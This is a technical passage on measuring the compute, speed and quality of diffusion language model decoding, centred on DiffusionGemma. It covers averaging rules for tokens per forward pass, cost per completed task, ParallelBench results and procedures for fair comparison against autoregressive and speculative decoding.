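DiffusionGemma decides block by block when to stop, so even a single answer has no single step count. Google DeepMind summarises it with "effective denoising steps", an average over blocks weighted by the number of output tokens in each:

effective denoising steps = (N_1 · C_1 + N_2 · C_2 + … + N_K · C_K) ÷ (C_1 + C_2 + … + C_K)

N_k is the number of steps for block k, and C_k is the number of tokens that block k contributes to the answer. In the earlier example of a 300-token answer, 256 tokens come from a block that takes 12 steps and 44 from a block that takes 8. The unweighted mean is 10 steps, while the mean weighted by C_k is (12 × 256 + 8 × 44) ÷ 300, or 11.4.

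Google DeepMind chose the weighting because a partly filled final block tends to need fewer steps, which lowers an unweighted mean. It probably needs fewer because every position after the end of the text holds the same padding token, which is easy to predict. The effect is largest for short answers, where the final block is one of two blocks or the only one.

The weighted figure is the number of steps the average output token went through. It should not be used to calculate total compute, because the model computes over all 256 positions of the final block however few it delivers. In the example, multiplying 11.4 steps by two blocks gives 22.8 steps, but the model ran 20. Total compute should be calculated from the total number of steps plus the storage passes.

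### The order of averaging

On Codeforces with reasoning, Google DeepMind reports 15.1 tokens per forward (TPF). The same table gives averages of 11,622 tokens and 959.6 passes per answer, and dividing one by the other gives 12.1. Both figures can be correct, because there are two ways to average a ratio:

mean of ratios = average over answers of (tokens ÷ passes)

ratio of totals = all tokens ÷ all passes

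If one answer has 1,000 tokens generated in 50 passes and another has 9,000 in 900, their TPFs are 20 and 10. The mean of these ratios is 15, but the ratio of totals is 10,000 ÷ 950, or about 10.5. The second answer used 95% of the passes but gets only half the weight in the mean of ratios. When longer answers have lower TPFs, as may well happen with hard programming problems, the mean of ratios is higher than the ratio of totals.

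Some of the gap would remain even if all answers had the same length. Two 1,000-token answers with TPFs of 20 and 10 take 50 and 100 passes. That is 2,000 tokens in 150 passes, or 13.3 per pass, whereas the mean of the two TPFs is 15. The more TPF varies between answers, the more the mean of ratios overstates the overall TPF.

Google DeepMind defines TPF for a single generation and says it averaged the efficiency metrics over all samples in each benchmark. That implies a mean of ratios, which Ma and colleagues also use for dInfer, and the reported numbers are consistent with it. The effective denoising steps for Codeforces also seem to be a mean of ratios. An answer of 11,622 tokens fills about 46 blocks, so 959.6 passes work out to about 20 denoising steps per block, more than the reported 17.1.

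The speed column in the same table uses the other rule. For Codeforces it lists 950.5 tokens per second, which is the average number of tokens divided by the average time of 12.23 seconds. Combining the two columns therefore gives wrong results. Dividing TPF by speed gives 15.9 milliseconds per Codeforces pass, but dividing the average time by the average number of passes gives 12.7 milliseconds.

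The mean of ratios suits questions about speed per answer, such as how many tokens per pass a user can expect on a typical request. Total compute must be calculated from the ratio of totals. TPF averages 19.74 over the seven benchmarks behind Google DeepMind's headline figure, which implies 13 positions and about 100 billion FLOP per output token. Dividing total tokens by total passes for the same benchmarks, with equal numbers of answers from each, gives 15.0. At that rate, the model processes 17 positions and uses about 130 billion FLOP per output token.

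The gap can be much larger or go the other way, so no fixed factor can correct for the averaging rule. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the reported TPF without reasoning is 16.9, but dividing average tokens by average passes gives 9.4. On IFEval without reasoning, the reported 9.0 is lower than the ratio of totals, 10.0, because the short answers there have the low TPFs, as they leave most of a block empty.

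### Variation between tasks

The table shows DiffusionGemma's published averages with reasoning on. The last two columns are calculated from the tokens and passes. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026 is a mathematics competition.

| Benchmark | Effective steps | Tokens per answer | Passes per answer | TPF from totals | Positions per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
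| GSM8K | 9.1 | 883 | 43.4 | 20.3 | 12.6 |
| HumanEval | 9.4 | 1,174 | 55.6 | 21.1 | 12.1 |
| AIME 2026 | 12.6 | 6,445 | 390.6 | 16.5 | 15.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.8 | 7,534 | 581.8 | 12.9 | 19.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 15.1 | 5,647 | 443.4 | 12.7 | 20.1 |
| Codeforces | 17.1 | 11,622 | 959.6 | 12.1 | 21.1 |

An answer on Codeforces takes 22 times as many passes as one on GSM8K, mostly because it has 13 times as many tokens. The rest of the difference comes from the schedule, which uses 1.7 times as many passes per token.

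Length and subject don't fully determine the number of steps. Google DeepMind asked the model for 20 binary digits under a fixed set of rules. The answer took 7 steps when each digit depended on the two digits the model had just written, but 4 when the same rules applied to a string in the prompt, so that the model could work out all the digits independently. Fine-tuning can also increase the number of steps. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, it raised the effective steps from 18.1 to 31.6, while the accuracy of the yes, no or maybe answers rose by only one percentage point.

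Average compute measured on one mix of tasks doesn't apply to another. With the same model and settings, raising the share of programming problems in the 1,000 requests from 10% to 50% would increase the average from 135 to 502 passes per answer, and from 17.7 to 20.5 positions per output token. Publishing tokens and passes for each task solves most of this problem, because readers can multiply both by their own number of requests for that task and add up the results.

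Speculative decoding has the same difficulty, because the acceptance rate depends on the text. *SPEED-Bench* (2026) measures acceptance across many subjects using prompts from 18 public sources, and measures throughput using a separate set of prompts sorted by length from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Google DeepMind used it to measure Gemma 4 with speculative decoding, but measured DiffusionGemma on the seven benchmarks. DiffusionGemma's reported 4.8-fold speed advantage over speculative decoding is therefore based on two different mixes of tasks.

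### Tokens as a denominator

Even an exact cost per token is hard to compare between models, because tokenizers split text differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. The number of characters per token differed by about 20 to 50% between tokenizers for most kinds, and by 100% for digits and emoji. For most models, it also differed by nearly a factor of ten between emoji and ordinary essays or code.

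A new version of a model can also change how much text a token covers. Willison's *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* quotes Anthropic as saying that the tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7 turns the same input into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. If the cost per token stays the same, the same page could cost up to 35% more. DiffusionGemma's two modes share a tokenizer, so their costs per token are comparable.

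Characters are a steadier unit, but the choice between characters and bytes matters when the languages differ. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) found that Bangla prompts took 1.11 tokens per byte of source text and 2.93 per character, while English prompts took 1.45 by either measure. Bangla took fewer tokens than English per byte but twice as many per character, because a Bangla character takes 2.64 bytes on average. A report on several languages should give the compute per character along with the number of bytes per character.

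Hidden reasoning can distort the denominator even more. Most providers of reasoning models charge for all the tokens but return only the final answer, perhaps with a summary of the reasoning, according to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost of generated tokens. At that median, dividing the total cost of generated tokens by the visible tokens alone would make each visible token look about 19 times as expensive. Reports should list reasoning tokens and answer tokens separately, and count both when converting tokens into compute.

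### Cost per completed task

A change to a decoder can reduce the compute used per token and still increase the compute used per answer. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) tested rules that accept drafted tokens the exact rule would reject. With one of these rules, Qwen3-8B produced 32% more tokens per round, but its answers became 40% longer, and it needed 2% more rounds in total.

A cost per completed task includes the length of the answer and also the failures. *Efficient Agents* (2025) uses a simple formula called cost-of-pass:

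cost per success = average cost of one attempt ÷ success rate

With reasoning, DiffusionGemma solves 96.3% of GSM8K problems and uses 43.4 passes per problem, or 45 per correct answer. Without reasoning, it solves 95.8% and uses 13.2 passes per problem, or 14 per correct answer. The reported TPF is almost the same in both cases (23.2 and 24.1), so readers given only TPF would miss the threefold difference in passes.

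The average has to include failed attempts, which often cost more than successful ones. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), failed runs cost 1.27 times as much as successful ones and lasted 4.07 times as long. GPT-5-nano had the lowest price per token, but it was the weakest model and needed the most calls and time per task.

Output tokens are an especially poor denominator for agents, which call a model many times per task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems. Input tokens accounted for most of the cost, because the agent feeds its growing history back into the model at every round. On average, the most expensive of the four runs on a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. Problems with a high average cost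 also varied the most from run to run, so a single run per task gives a poor estimate for the tasks that account for most of the cost.

The definition of "completed" can change which model looks cheapest. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.6-sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, at $0.127, but ranked third when total cost was divided by the number of tasks solved in all 20 attempts. GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth by the first measure and second by the other. Cost per successful attempt suits a buyer who can check the result and try again, while the stricter measure suits one who needs the agent to work every time.

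### When a stuck model looks cheap

A model stuck in repetition meets both of DiffusionGemma's stopping conditions after very few steps, because repeated text is easy to predict. Step counts and TPF then make a failed answer look efficient.

Google DeepMind gives two examples of this failure, which happened often in the early version of the model. On a genetics question, the model began with sound reasoning and then filled its output with the digit 1. On a physics question, it derived the correct result, checked it several times, and then wrote closing parentheses until it ran out of tokens. It gave no final answer in either case. Further training removed most such failures, though the released model still repeats itself in rare cases.

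A stuck answer takes few passes per token but often many in total, because it runs to the token limit. Suppose 99 answers have 1,000 tokens each and take 50 passes each, and one stuck answer runs to 50,000 tokens. If each of its blocks stops at the second step, the earliest point the sampler allows, the stuck answer takes 587 passes. Including it raises TPF, calculated from the totals, from 20 to 27, so the decoder appears about a third more efficient even though passes per usable answer rise by 12%, from 50 to 56.

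When Google DeepMind timed the closed model Mercury 2 for a published comparison, a few answers on some benchmarks got stuck in a reasoning loop and reached the 50,000-token limit at extremely high speed without returning a valid response. The researchers kept these answers in the data and note that they bias the speed estimate upward. They also say these answers are why Mercury 2 seemed faster at high reasoning effort (600 tokens per second) than at medium effort (547).

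Liang and colleagues describe a related failure, in which the model predicts the end-of-text marker too soon. When LLaDA-8B could fill all 256 positions in any order, 99.8% of its answers ended within the first 64 tokens unless the software blocked early markers. A decoder that stops at the marker would record very little compute for these answers.

To catch both failures, a report can give the share of answers that reached the token limit, the share with no final answer, and the compute used per correct answer. It also helps to sort the answers by passes per token and read those with the fewest.

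### An uncertainty interval for the total

If the log covers every request, the total is a sum and has no sampling error. An interval is necessary when someone measures a sample and projects the result to more traffic. For a projection to N requests from a random sample of n answers, an approximate 95% interval is:

total ≈ N × (mean ± 1.96 × s ÷ √n)

In the service with 10% programming problems, the difference between the two types alone gives the number of passes per answer a standard deviation, s, of about 275. A sample of 400 answers would then estimate the mean of 135 passes to within 27, or 20%. Projected to a million requests, that is 135 million passes, plus or minus 27 million. Getting within 5% would require a sample of about 6,400 answers. If the operator knows each type's share of the traffic, it can sample the types separately and weight the results by those shares, which removes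 the differences between types from the error.

For a ratio such as positions per output token, or for a small sample with a long tail, a bootstrap works better than the formula:

1. Record the positions processed and the output tokens for each of the n answers.
2. Draw n answers from the sample at random, with replacement, and keep the two numbers for each answer together.
3. Divide the total positions by the total tokens.
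4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

When the sample includes several runs of the same task, the interval should be computed by drawing tasks rather than individual runs, because runs of the same task resemble each other. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) does this with 40 tasks and three runs of each. Treating those runs as 120 independent answers would make the interval too narrow.

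Neither method allows for a wrong parameter count, a change in the traffic or a retrained model. Liang and colleagues trained their model with three different random seeds, and the average number of passes on GSM8K was 76.8 ± 1.9. Resampling one model's answers can't show this variation. Rare answers that use a lot of compute are harder to allow for. If one answer in 1,000 gets stuck and runs to the limit, a sample of 400 has a two-in-three chance of containing none, and the bootstrap can't resample an answer that isn't in the sample. Keeping running totals of passes, positions and tokens for all traffic avoids this problem.

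## Comparing decoding schedules at equal quality or equal cost

A schedule that needs fewer passes or operations may also give worse answers. Exact speculative decoding avoids this problem because it leaves the main model's output distribution unchanged. In diffusion decoding, quality tends to fall as each pass fills more positions, so a fair comparison requires measuring both quality and compute at several settings.

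### Why filling several positions at once costs quality

A diffusion model's probabilities for each position depend on the current text, but not on the tokens the software is about to pick at other positions. So if the software picks two tokens in the same pass, it draws them as if they were independent.

Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelBench*, give the example of a decoder that mixes "New York" and "Mexico City" into "New City". Suppose the correct probabilities are 40% for "New York", 35% for "Mexico City" and 25% for "Kansas City". A perfect model then gives "New" 40% as the first word and "City" 60% as the second. Independent draws produce these pairs:

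| First word | York (40%) | City (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| New (40%) | 16% | 24%, wrong |
| Mexico (35%) | 14%, wrong | 21% |
| Kansas (25%) | 10%, wrong | 15% |

The decoder writes a wrong pair 48% of the time, although every probability it uses is correct. Always taking the most likely word is even worse here, because it gives "New City" every time. Filling one position first takes a second pass but solves the problem, because once the text contains "New", the model gives "York" a probability of 100%.

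The usual measure of this loss is the conditional total correlation, which is the sum of the entropies of the individual positions minus their joint entropy. In the example it is 1.56 + 0.97 − 1.56 = 0.97 bits. Kang and colleagues measure a model's error by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They prove that for any model this error is at least the total correlation of the tokens filled in each pass, summed over all passes. This lower bound is zero when each pass fills one token.

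The model's predictions for each position don't determine the total correlation. Two independent fair coin flips and two copies of the same flip have identical probabilities at each position, but their total correlations are 0 and 1 bit, respectively. *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues, 2026) points out that most decoders choose positions from these separate probabilities, which can bound the loss but not determine it.

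The total correlation of a set of tokens is at most the sum of their entropies, excluding the largest. DiffusionGemma's entropy budget limits this sum, so it caps the total correlation of each set of tokens the sampler accepts. Google DeepMind still warns that choosing tokens simultaneously can occasionally introduce local inconsistencies.

### What exact speculative decoding guarantees

Speculative decoding also handles several tokens in one pass, but the target model checks each drafted token given the ones before it. With the standard acceptance rule, a token x to which the drafter gives probability d(x) and the target gives p(x) appears with probability:

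min(d(x), p(x)) + max(0, p(x) − d(x)) = p(x)

The first term covers cases where the drafter proposes x and the software accepts it, and the second covers cases where the software rejects another token and draws x as the replacement. In the earlier example, the drafter gave a token a probability of 50% and the target gave it 40%. The software therefore accepts the token four times out of five when the drafter proposes it, so it appears 40% of the time. If there is only one other token, it appears 60% of the time, made up of the 50% of cases where the drafter proposes it and the 10% where the software rejects the first token.

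The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The values d and p must be the probabilities that the models actually sample from, after any temperature setting or removal of unlikely tokens.
- The target must compute p from the accepted text, so the software has to discard everything after the first rejection.
- The replacement must come from the part of the target's distribution that exceeds the drafter's. Drawing it from the target's full distribution would give the first token in the example 44% instead of 40%.
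- The software must not loosen the acceptance rule, as Draxler and colleagues did to raise the number of tokens per call.

Exact decoding preserves the probabilities of outputs, so two runs with the same random seed can still produce different texts. Small rounding differences between a pass over one position and a pass over several can also change which token is chosen when the top candidates are nearly tied.

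The guarantee no longer holds if the decoder skips the check. Kang and colleagues tested this with Medusa, which adds extra prediction heads to an autoregressive model and normally verifies their guesses. When they made Medusa accept a fixed number of tokens per step instead, quality dropped significantly at two tokens per step, even when the task was to copy a list.

### ParallelBench

Kang and colleagues first worked out how a perfect model would do on simple list operations. Copying a list, or replacing the item at a given position, has a total correlation of zero, so the model can fill every position at once. Replacing one item at random has a total correlation of at most 1.44 bits, because whether one position changes depends on whether the others do. If the model draws every position of a long list at once, it makes exactly one replacement about 37% of the time.

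Shuffling is harder because no item may appear twice, and its total correlation grows without limit as the list gets longer. By their formula, a perfect model shuffles a 10-item list correctly 25% of the time when it fills two positions per pass, but only about once in 2,800 attempts when it fills all ten at once.

A confidence threshold doesn't solve both problems. When one randomly chosen item out of ten has to change, the model gives each position a 90% chance of staying the same. With any threshold below 0.9, the decoder then fills all ten positions with the original items and fails the task. In a shuffle, the confidence stays at 50% or less until one position is left, so a threshold above 0.5 gives correct lists but no speed-up.

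ParallelBench extends these operations to 17 tasks in three groups. In ten tasks, the model gets a line of waiting customers and has to copy, sort, reverse or shuffle it, or insert, remove or replace a person at a given or random position. Five are writing tasks: summarising, paraphrasing, and building a sentence from four words at three levels of difficulty. The last two are 4 × 4 puzzles, Sudoku and the Latin square (a grid in which no symbol may repeat in a row or column). ParallelBench scores lists and puzzles by exact match with a valid answer, and writing mainly with a grammar checker.

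The researchers compared two ways of choosing how many positions to fill. Fixed schedules fill the same number at every step, chosen at random or by the model's confidence. Threshold schedules fill every position whose confidence exceeds a limit between 0.5 and 1.0. The main results are for LLaDA 1.5, an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model, with lists of three to six names:

- Copying stayed near perfect at every number of tokens per step.
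- Replacing a person at a given place was right less than half the time even at one token per step, but got no worse with more.
- Replacing a random person started near 100% and fell quickly.
- Shuffling fell fastest, from near perfect to zero.
- Grammar started near perfect in all the writing tasks shown and fell least for paraphrasing and most for sentences built from unrelated words.

The errors look like the "New City" example. When asked to shuffle the names Jack Burns, Jessica Martin and Tyler Lopez, the model returned Jessica Lopez, Jack Burns and Tyler Martin. In a paraphrase, it wrote "an disrespectful student".

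A second test used lists of 15 names. The open diffusion models, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream 7B, filled two tokens per step, while the closed diffusion model Mercury used its own schedule. Each task has about 100 prompts, so scores near 50% have a margin of error of about 10 points.

| Correct answers, % | Reverse | Shuffle | Sudoku | Latin square | Grammar, unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 1.5 (diffusion) | 99 | 18 | 31 | 35 | 72 |
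| Dream 7B (diffusion) | 91 | 87 | 95 | 35 | 56 |
| Mercury (diffusion) | 100 | 92 | 11 | 59 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (autoregressive) | 65 | 85 | 2 | 88 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (autoregressive) | 100 | 96 | 0 | 24 | 99 |

LLaDA 1.5 fits the theory's prediction, since reversing a list has one correct answer and shuffling has many. But total correlation doesn't fully explain the other rows. The two autoregressive models fail at Sudoku, where total correlation is zero, and Llama also does badly on the Latin square.

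The drop also depends on the model and the test. *Enabling Approximate Joint Sampling in Diffusion LMs* (2025) tested Dream's base model on the sentence-building tasks. The model scored 82, 87 and 69 on the easy, medium and hard sets when tokens were drawn jointly, and 81, 77 and 63 when they were drawn four at a time in parallel. On GSM8K, Liang and colleagues measured a much steeper fall for LLaDA-8B, from 77.4% of problems solved at one token per step to 74.8% at two, 43.6% at four and 21.2% at eight.

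Kang and colleagues found only slight losses on GSM8K with LLaDA 1.5. The schedule may explain the difference, because Liang and colleagues made the model take all its tokens from a block of 32 positions, which leaves fewer safe choices at each step. The size of the loss also depends on the quality measure. In the writing tasks, grammar scores fell sharply, while ROUGE-L and BERTScore, two common measures of similarity to a reference text, fell only mildly.

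Threshold schedules gave a better overall trade-off than fixed ones, but they got worse abruptly when the threshold was too low. The experiment also included an "oracle" to see how much better they could be. For each prompt, the oracle used the correct answer to pick the threshold that gave the best result in the fewest steps. It was more accurate than any single threshold and much faster than thresholds of comparable accuracy. No real decoder could close the whole gap, because choosing among several outputs after seeing the answer also rewards lucky guesses.

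Other remedies helped less than the oracle. Fine-tuning LLaDA 1.5 on each task raised accuracy on replacement at a given position to nearly 100%, even with parallel decoding, but shuffling still got worse with more tokens per step. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the losses but used eight times as many output tokens. Of three newer schedules tested on LLaDA 1.5, one beat the confidence threshold and two did worse.

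### How many passes a text needs

*Optimal inference schedules for masked diffusion models* (Chen, Cong and Li, 2025) gives the exact expected error of any schedule that fills random positions using a perfect model. The calculation starts from a curve showing how much information, on average, a given number of known tokens carries about another token. The curve starts at zero and rises as more tokens become known. A decoder updates its predictions only between passes, so the information it uses follows the curve in steps. The expected error is the area between the curve and the steps. Large steps therefore add little error where the curve is flat and a lot where it is steep.

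The area under the curve is the total correlation. The area above it, up to its final height, is called the dual total correlation. If C is the smaller of the two and ε is the allowed error, there is a schedule for n positions that needs at most this many passes:

passes ≤ 2 + (1 + log n) · (1 + ⌈C ÷ ε⌉)

With 1,000 positions, natural logarithms and a C of ten times the allowed error, the limit is about 89 passes. Some long texts need far fewer passes. For example, a string of random coin flips that must contain an even number of heads has a total correlation of 1 bit at any length. The decoder can draw all but one of the flips in the first pass and the remaining flip in the second, with no error.

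In ordinary prose, nearly every word depends on others nearby, so the total correlation probably grows in proportion to the length. If so, the formula predicts little or no saving. The saving can be larger when a text closely follows its prompt, as a copied list does, because little dependence is left among the text's own tokens.

Chen and colleagues also prove that no sampler is fast for every distribution. In some codes, any j symbols are independent and together determine the rest. The best schedule fills j positions in one pass and the others in a second, but a sampler that isn't given j needs a number of passes roughly proportional to the length to find that schedule.

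*Serial Depth of Adaptive Parallel Sampling* (Wen, 2026) extends the analysis to rules that adapt to the tokens already drawn. The minimum average number of rounds needed for a given error ranges from about log log n to a number proportional to n, depending on the distribution. In tests on two trained models, across five kinds of text, a schedule based on this theory predicted held-out text better in five rounds than random selection did in eight.

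The order of large and small steps also matters. *Masked diffusion as random sequential adsorption* (2026) solves a simplified model in which each symbol depends on its neighbours up to an adjustable distance. The best schedule takes small steps first and large ones later. With this schedule, the error was largest when the dependence reached about five positions and fell at longer distances, because more predictable data are easier to decode in parallel. An evenly spaced schedule wastes most of its passes in the later part, where there is little error to avoid, so it can make diffusion look worse than it is.

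### DiffusionGemma against its autoregressive parent

DiffusionGemma's two modes share the same weights, so comparing scores separates the effect of the decoding schedule from the effect of retraining. The table gives Google DeepMind's results for both modes and for the parent model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, all with reasoning on.

| Benchmark | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, autoregressive | Gemma 4 |
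|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| HumanEval | 94.5 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| AIME 2026 | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| Codeforces (Elo rating) | 1429 | 1569 | 1718 |

On AIME, diffusion mode scores 19.2 points below Gemma 4, and 15.1 of those points are the gap between the same model's autoregressive and diffusion modes. On LiveCodeBench, diffusion mode scores 8.0 points below Gemma 4, but the schedule accounts for only 2.3 of those points and retraining for the rest. A comparison based on GSM8K alone would show almost no loss in quality. Some of the gap attributed to the schedule may come from answer length, because autoregressive answers averaged 5,184 tokens across seven benchmarks and diffusion answers averaged 4,001.

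Most of DiffusionGemma's speed comes from the second stage of its training. After the first stage, which taught the model to fill noisy blocks, it produced about 5 tokens per forward pass (TPF). The second stage combined reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, with sampler distillation, which trains the model to produce in a few steps text that would otherwise take many. This stage raised TPF to nearly 20, increased the average score on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench by 10 points, and nearly halved the length of the model's answers.

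This training makes the model more certain of its predictions, so blocks meet the stopping rule sooner. It probably also reduces the independence error. If the model in the city example learned to always write "New York", it could fill both words at once without a mistake, but its text would be less varied, which accuracy scores don't measure.

Google DeepMind also measured how the score depends on the number of denoising steps. After the first stage, the score kept improving up to 192 steps. After the second, it rose steadily up to 48 steps and then flattened. For the second curve, the researchers turned off adaptive stopping and fixed the temperature at 1, so the curve doesn't show how much quality a user would lose by lowering the step limit in the recommended sampler.

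The next table combines quality and cost for the seven benchmarks on which Google DeepMind reports average lengths. The seconds and operations are estimates for an H100 handling one request at a time. The operations include only the weight arithmetic for generated text and exclude the drafter. The rows with speculative decoding assume that it is exact and checks five positions per pass.

| System | Average score | Tokens per answer | Seconds | Trillion FLOP |
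|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, reasoning | 89.3 | 7,207 | 35 | 55 |
| The same, with speculative decoding | 89.3 | 7,207 | 24 | 198 |
| DiffusionGemma, autoregressive, reasoning | 86.3 | 5,184 | 25 | 40 |
| Gemma 4, no reasoning | 83.9 | 1,816 | 8.9 | 14 |
| The same, with speculative decoding | 83.9 | 1,816 | 6.0 | 50 |
| DiffusionGemma, diffusion, reasoning | 80.8 | 4,001 | 2.9 | 527 |
| DiffusionGemma, autoregressive, no reasoning | 75.9 | 1,025 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
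| DiffusionGemma, diffusion, no reasoning | 72.6 | 829 | 0.6 | 133 |

Diffusion and Gemma 4 are closest in quality when diffusion uses reasoning and Gemma 4 does not. Compared with Gemma 4 using speculative decoding, diffusion then does about ten times as much arithmetic and scores three points lower. It generates 4.8 times as many tokens per second but is only about twice as fast overall, because it needs more than twice as many tokens to come close to the same quality.

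The best setting depends on whether the limit is on time or operations. With a limit of three seconds per answer, only the two diffusion settings qualify. With a limit of 133 trillion operations, Gemma 4 with reasoning scores 89.3 and diffusion without reasoning scores 72.6. The times apply only to a lightly loaded GPU, since autoregressive decoding has higher throughput at large batch sizes.

### Comparisons at matched compute

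*Task-Dependent Inference-Compute Scaling Frontiers* (Khalil and Kundu) compared the autoregressive Qwen2.5 with the diffusion models Dream and LLaDA at matched inference FLOP, and found that which did better depended on the task. On problems whose answers must satisfy a set of constraints, Qwen2.5 levelled off at about 31%, while diffusion reached 98.7%. On GSM8K, autoregressive decoding reached 97.1% and was more than ten times as efficient per FLOP as diffusion.

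The study scored its two halves differently. A constraint problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was right, which suits a user who can check the answers. For GSM8K, the researchers scored the majority answer. This difference could explain part of the contrast in results, because varied attempts raise the chance that at least one is right but don't help a majority vote in the same way.

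Diffusion has a plausible advantage in satisfying constraints, because the prediction at each position in a block can depend on later positions. Google DeepMind gives a small example in which the prompt asks for the result of a calculation before the reasoning. Gemma 4 began with −1 and had to correct itself, while DiffusionGemma revised its first guess during refinement and gave the correct answer, −25.

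In ParallelBench, the diffusion model Dream solved 95% of the Sudokus and Qwen2.5 7B only 2%, but on the Latin square Qwen2.5 7B led by 88% to 35%. Two other diffusion models, LLaDA and Mercury, failed most of the Sudokus. These scores don't support a general rule that diffusion does better on constraint problems, and a result for one such problem may not carry over even to a similar one. Both puzzles forbid repeated symbols, but these Sudokus have one solution and a Latin square has many.

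Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared models at equal training compute instead. They trained an autoregressive model and three kinds of diffusion model at five budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. The diffusion models were MDLM, which uses masked diffusion; Duo, which starts from random tokens, as DiffusionGemma does; and Eso-LM, a hybrid with a KV cache. To predict text as well as the autoregressive model, MDLM needed about 14 times as much training compute, Duo 23 times and Eso-LM 32 times.

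The ranking changed when the researchers measured generation. They drew 1,000 samples per setting and used Llama-2 7B to judge how natural the text was. For each level of quality, they looked for the highest throughput on an H100 with the largest batch that fit in memory. The autoregressive model produced the best text and led at speeds below 200 tokens per second. Duo led from 200 to 400 and above 600, and Eso-LM led from 400 to 600. MDLM, which had been the best diffusion model at prediction, did not lead at any speed.

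Sahoo and colleagues also scaled all four designs to 1.7 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on arithmetic. Duo solved 65.8% of GSM8K problems, ahead of the autoregressive model at 62.9%, MDLM at 58.8% and Eso-LM at 33.4%. But every model generated one token at a time in this test, so the results don't measure quality under parallel decoding.

### How to run a fair comparison

Gwak and colleagues recommend fixing the workload, reporting all model evaluations and comparing a few settings of each method at matched quality. A full procedure adds a second unit of cost and a comparison at matched cost:

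1. Fix the prompts, the output limit and the quality measure. The tasks should include some with many valid answers, where parallel decoding is most likely to fail.
2. Choose the settings to vary for each method, such as the confidence threshold or the number of steps, and run the test at several values from slow to fast.
3. Tune both sides equally, on different prompts from those in the final test. The autoregressive baseline should have a KV cache and speculative decoding if a real service would use them.
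4. Keep the hardware, numerical precision, serving software and batch size the same.
5. Plot quality against at least two units of cost, such as FLOP per answer and seconds per answer.
6. Read each plot in both directions. At the same quality, compare the costs, and at the same cost, compare the quality. Don't extend a curve beyond the settings tested.

Google DeepMind's chart of quality against speed does not meet the fourth condition. It includes DiffusionGemma on one H100 at 8 bits, Nemotron Diffusion 14B also on one H100 but at 16 bits, LLaDA 2.1 Flash on eight newer B200s, and Mercury 2 through a public interface. Google DeepMind notes that 8-bit precision typically makes a model about 1.5 times as fast. The chart can show which service responds faster, but not how much of the difference comes from the schedule.

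The results of Liang and colleagues on GSM8K show why one unit of cost isn't enough. All five rows are for LLaDA-8B or a retrained version of it:

| Method | Correct answers | Forward passes | Speed relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per step | 77.4% | 256 | 1.0 |
| Two tokens per step | 74.8% | 128 | 2.0 |
| dLLM-Cache, which reuses stored results | 76.9% | 256 | 4.3 |
| Fast-dLLM, which uses a confidence threshold | 75.8% | 84 | 4.3 |
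| Retrained model with adaptive decoding | 77.6% | 76 | 5.2 |

dLLM-Cache and Fast-dLLM are equally fast, but one runs three times as many passes as the other. A plot of quality against passes would show no benefit at all from dLLM-Cache. The last row has the opposite discrepancy. It runs 3.4 times fewer passes than the baseline but is 5.2 times as fast, so something besides the number of passes must differ between the two runs.

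Kang and colleagues found that quality plotted against time looked much like quality plotted against tokens per step, and concluded that tokens per step are sufficient. That holds when every pass takes about the same time, but not when only one of the methods uses a cache. Readers also need to know whether both costs were measured. Liang and colleagues calculated the speed of three other methods in their comparison from published pass counts, so the two cost columns contain the same information for those methods.

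### Scores that combine accuracy and parallelism

Several papers reduce the whole curve to one number. Qian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *d3LLM*, propose Accuracy Under Parallelism (AUP), a weighted area under the plot of accuracy against TPF. For settings with TPF ρ_1, ρ_2 and so on, in increasing order, and accuracies y_1, y_2 and so on, in percent:

AUP = ρ_1 · y_1 + sum over i ≥ 2 of (ρ_i − ρ_(i−1)) · (y_i · W(y_i) + y_(i−1) · W(y_(i−1))) ÷ 2

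W(y) = min(e^(−3(1 − y/y_max)), 1)

Here y_max is the best accuracy on the task, so the weight W shrinks as accuracy falls below it. The score also excludes any setting whose accuracy is more than five points below that of the slowest setting. Qian and colleagues added the weight and the cut-off because the area alone would give a high score to a decoder that is very fast but mostly wrong. On GSM8K, their method scored 637.7 and the next best scored 358.1.

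For LLaDA-8B on GSM8K, the settings that decode one and two tokens per step together give an AUP of 150, and the faster settings fall below the cut-off. If another method reached 90% on GSM8K, y_max would rise and LLaDA's score would drop to 125, although LLaDA hadn't changed. This can happen in practice because *CForce* (2026) takes y_max from the methods in its own comparison. *Multi-Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the name AUP for a formula without the weight or the first term, which would give the same two settings a score of 76.

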